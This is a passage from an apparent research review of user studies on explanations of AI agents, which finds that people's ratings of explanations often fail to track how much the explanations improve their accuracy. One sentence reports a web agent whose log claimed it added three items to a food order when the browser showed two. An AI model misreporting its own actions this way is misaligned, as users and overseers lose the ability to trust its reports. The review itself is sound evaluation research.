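| *I Don't Think So*, Frogger | DISAGREEMENTS against HIGHLIGHTS | Choose the better player | Higher | Satisfaction | No significant difference | No |
| *I Don't Think So*, highway | DISAGREEMENTS against HIGHLIGHTS | Say which driver shows a trait more | Higher for one of two pairs | Preference | No clear preference | Unclear |
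| Admoni and colleagues | Text against video | Match a summary to its agent | No significant difference | Preference | 75.5% chose text | No |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022 | Chart against animation | Answer questions about a robot team | Higher | Seven qualities | Only completeness higher | Partly |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026 | Team summary against separate flowcharts | Answer questions about a robot team | Higher | Seven qualities | Only completeness higher | Partly |
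| Lee and colleagues, 2022 | Clips based on the viewer's beliefs against a baseline | Predict a robot's path | No overall difference | Informativeness | No significant difference | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Tests and tailored clips against fixed clips | Predict a robot's path | Higher | Understanding; helpfulness | No significant difference | No |

Accuracy improved on at least one test in 11 of the 14 comparisons. In four of those 11, people also rated the summary that improved accuracy higher on some measure or for some agents.

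A "No" in the last column usually means that the gain in accuracy was statistically significant and the difference in ratings was not, so the ratings may still have differed by less than the study could detect. The effect sizes in the 2026 paper by Boggess and colleagues suggest that this happens. Their team summaries raised accuracy by about one standard deviation (d = 0.96), but only one of the seven ratings rose significantly. Their written answers to questions about the team raised accuracy by two to three standard deviations, and all seven ratings rose. People may notice that an explanation is better only when it is much better.

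Weak sensitivity can't explain every row, though. In the text study, ratings changed a great deal while accuracy hardly did, and the altered images raised accuracy but lowered satisfaction.

### Omissions that viewers cannot see

Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out, which fits several rows. If this is why preference and accuracy differ, people should lower their ratings once they learn how little they understood.

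Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with a program that predicts whether borrowers will default. They started from the "illusion of explanatory depth", a finding by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil that people rate their knowledge of familiar devices lower once they have to explain how the devices work. Participants saw 16 loan requests with the program's predictions. Colors showed how far each fact about a borrower, such as the number of dependents, had pushed the prediction above or below the average. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the program from 1 to 7:

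| Stage | 107 people working alone online | 40 people with a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not included |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the program works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group ended up rating its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanations. On average, people had answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing. Taking the test did not lower the ratings in either group, but seeing the results did. Several studies in the table collected their ratings when people had answered the questions but did not yet know their scores.

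Chromik and colleagues had no control group, so part of the drop may be due to disappointment at a low score. Being asked the same question up to five times may also have made participants think they should change their answer. But researchers have since reported a similar illusion with a program that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

In the 2026 robot-team study by Boggess and colleagues, most ratings stayed flat even though people knew their scores, which limits how much hidden omissions can explain. Feedback may make people more modest about what they understood without leading them to credit one summary or blame the other.

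Researchers also can't use people's confidence in single answers to find out whether an explanation contains useful information about the agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, people who had seen a short video were right in 31% of the answers they felt unconfident about and 60% of those they felt very confident about. (They called only five answers very unconfident, too few to count.) With heat maps, the figures were 17% and 24%, so even very confident answers were no better than guesses. With a one-line description of the agent's next action, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time. People could tell their good answers from their bad ones when the explanation contained useful information about the goal, but they were often confident when it did not.

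### Ratings without a comparison

Satisfaction may have stayed flat in the Frogger study and the reward-bar studies because each group saw only one kind of summary and had nothing to compare it with. But Huber and colleagues also showed each group only one kind of summary in 2021, and satisfaction rose after one of their tasks.

If the missing comparison were the main cause, people who see both kinds of summary should give higher ratings to the kind that makes them more accurate. In the highway experiment in *I Don't Think So*, everyone saw both kinds, but most people still called them equally beneficial. This is only weak evidence against the missing comparison as a full explanation, because accuracy clearly rose for just one pair of drivers.

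The robot-team studies are stronger evidence because people used both formats and still rated them about equally on most qualities, although participants in the 2026 study rated the first format before seeing the second. The second experiment by Amitai and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with this explanation, because people ranked the formats side by side and more than half put the most accurate one last.

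In the goal-identification study, where everyone used all four types of explanation, the short video ranked first in both accuracy and ratings, but the order of the other three differed between the two measures. People seem to form clearer opinions when they can compare explanations, but those opinions only sometimes match what helps them.

### Stated reasons and easy reading

People may also rate a summary highly because it is easy to follow or explains what they see. One participant in the text study by Admoni and colleagues praised the text because it "describes information that isn't visible in the video". Viewers cannot check that information against the clips because the clips don't show it.

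People sometimes trust a written account even when they could check it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in a web agent's log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an experiment that resembles the comparison of text and video. People looked at photos of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was wrong a quarter of the time, and explained it in one of two ways. It either listed the main ingredients it had recognized or showed four photos of meals that it considered similar. The list states a reason, as a text summary does, while the photos leave people to draw their own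 conclusion, as clips do. The 65 people who received explanations saw both kinds:

| | Ingredient list | Example photos |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| People who trusted it more | 65% | 35% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01 for the difference in the last row). Buçinca and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an almost identical setup, which few researchers in this field have done, and got the same main results.

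Overall, however, people were about as accurate with the list, which they preferred, as with the photos. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the figures in the table work out to about 73% correct with the list and 74% with the photos, and the difference was not significant. Whether people were wrong to prefer the list depends on how much a missed error matters, which is little for a guess about a meal and a great deal for a medical dose. The evidence about errors is also limited, because each person saw 12 meals with each type of explanation, and only about three of those had wrong recommendations.

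Ease of reading does not explain this preference, because people in a separate experiment rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than the photos. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who were busy judging meals didn't examine the lists closely and accepted the recommendation. They also suggest that people thought an AI with more demanding explanations was more competent. When 11 other people did the task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photos, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations more carefully. Preference may therefore depend on how much attention people pay, though that group was small.

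Effort better explains the low satisfaction with the altered images. Neither effort nor stated reasons can explain why people often rated HIGHLIGHTS and random clips alike, since both are silent videos of the same game.

### Different questions

Ratings and test results may conflict because they measure different things. Participants in the text study may have been right that the text described the agent better, and it may still not have helped them pick the agent out of three videos.

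This is only part of the explanation, because people's ratings don't always follow their accuracy even when the two questions match. They did for completeness in the robot-team studies. But in the reward-bar study by Septon and colleagues, satisfaction did not change, although most of the questionnaire was about the task. In the meal experiment, the task was to assess fat content, and 68% said that the AI with ingredient lists had helped them more with this, although they were no more accurate with it.

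The reasons participants gave, together with the differences in what they were asked, explain the text study's results reasonably well. The flat satisfaction ratings are more likely to have arisen because participants couldn't see what a summary left out and had no other summary to compare it with, and because the studies were too small to detect modest differences. The robot-team results are the hardest to explain.

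### The case for testing people

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its "actionability", which they define as its ability to affect or change what people do. They object to relying on ratings alone, because answers can depend on the participants and the wording of the questions. They also criticize researchers who use standard satisfaction questionnaires without a grounding in survey design, then call an explanation successful without testing whether it serves its purpose.

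Such tests are still uncommon. Only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study of any kind, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*.

That paper concludes that self-reports provide very weak or even misleading information about whether an explanation works. It says that the reward-bar study by Septon and colleagues and the 2023 study of altered images also found that people performed poorly but felt confident. This overstates the agreement, because Septon and colleagues report average ratings for each group, not whether the more confident people were more accurate. The paper also misdescribes their task as choosing the better agent, when participants ranked one agent's priorities.

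Ratings sometimes agree with accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who got explanations with 19 people who saw only the AI's recommendations. Explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74% and also raised ratings of helpfulness, understanding and trust. The ratings reflected the benefit of having an explanation but were a poor guide to which explanation was better at revealing errors.

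Gyevnar and Towers would also keep the ratings but use them differently. They want researchers to check whether people's beliefs match their performance, because someone with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who has seen no explanation. They also think ratings may indicate whether people will adopt an explanation.

### Whether people would use the summary

A summary only helps people who watch it, so a pleasant summary can lead to more correct choices than a more informative one that fewer people watch. Suppose 80% of users watch the pleasant summary, and 70% of those choose the better of two agents. Only 30% watch the informative one, but 85% of those choose correctly. If users who don't watch guess at random, 66% of all users choose correctly with the pleasant summary and about 61% with the informative one.

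Those numbers are invented, and no study in the table measured whether people would watch a summary if they could skip it, but the concern is realistic. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the web agent running while they did other things, and many found it frustrating to return to its long record. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". People who find checking this tedious may stop doing it, even if they would be accurate when they tried.

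Accuracy tests hide this problem because they make people pay attention. Buçinca and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same meals and kinds of explanation, but this time 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so the test did not show that one would help people catch more errors in actual use. When asked which AI they would rather use to judge meals, 62% chose the one with example photos, whereas people who had actually judged meals preferred the other one.

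Several tests of policy summaries are more like this prediction task than a real decision. For example, people rarely need to match a summary to one of three videos. Choosing which agent should play for you is closer to a real decision, though in most of the studies the only stake was a bonus of a few cents.

### Faults in the accuracy tests

Some tests favor one format, as the questions about reward bars and robot charts did, and some are easy even without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to measure how much people can work out for themselves.

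Most studies also use very few agents and questions, so one odd clip can decide a result, as the hesitant frog and the drivers in the right-most lane did. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. If a study tests n people on m pairs of agents, the uncertainty in the average benefit of a summary is roughly

standard error = √(σ²ₚₐᵢᵣₛ / m + σ²ₚₑₒₚₗₑ / n)

The first σ is the standard deviation of the benefit across pairs of agents, and the second is its standard deviation across people. If the first is 20 percentage points and the study has three pairs, the standard error is at least 11.5 points, however many people take part. The p-values in these studies mostly reflect only the variation between people, so they make the results look more general than they are.

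Using several summaries of each agent would help. Septon and colleagues made ten different frequency-based summaries for the highway and five for Pacman, but they don't mention varying the HIGHLIGHTS summaries. HIGHLIGHTS would also select different clips if it were run on different recordings.

All the agents in the table act in games or simulations, where researchers can get the right answer from a score or a reward function. Gyevnar and Towers consider simple environments a necessary first step, but want researchers to move closer to the conditions in which people will use the agents. The right answer may be less clear in those conditions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the web agent was working, so the researchers adjusted their scoring. One participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable.

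People can also want different things from an agent. *I Don't Think So* gives the example of self-driving cars, where some buyers put safety first and others would give up a little of it to arrive sooner. Researchers can test whether buyers learned from a summary which car is more cautious, but they can't score a buyer's choice of car as right or wrong.
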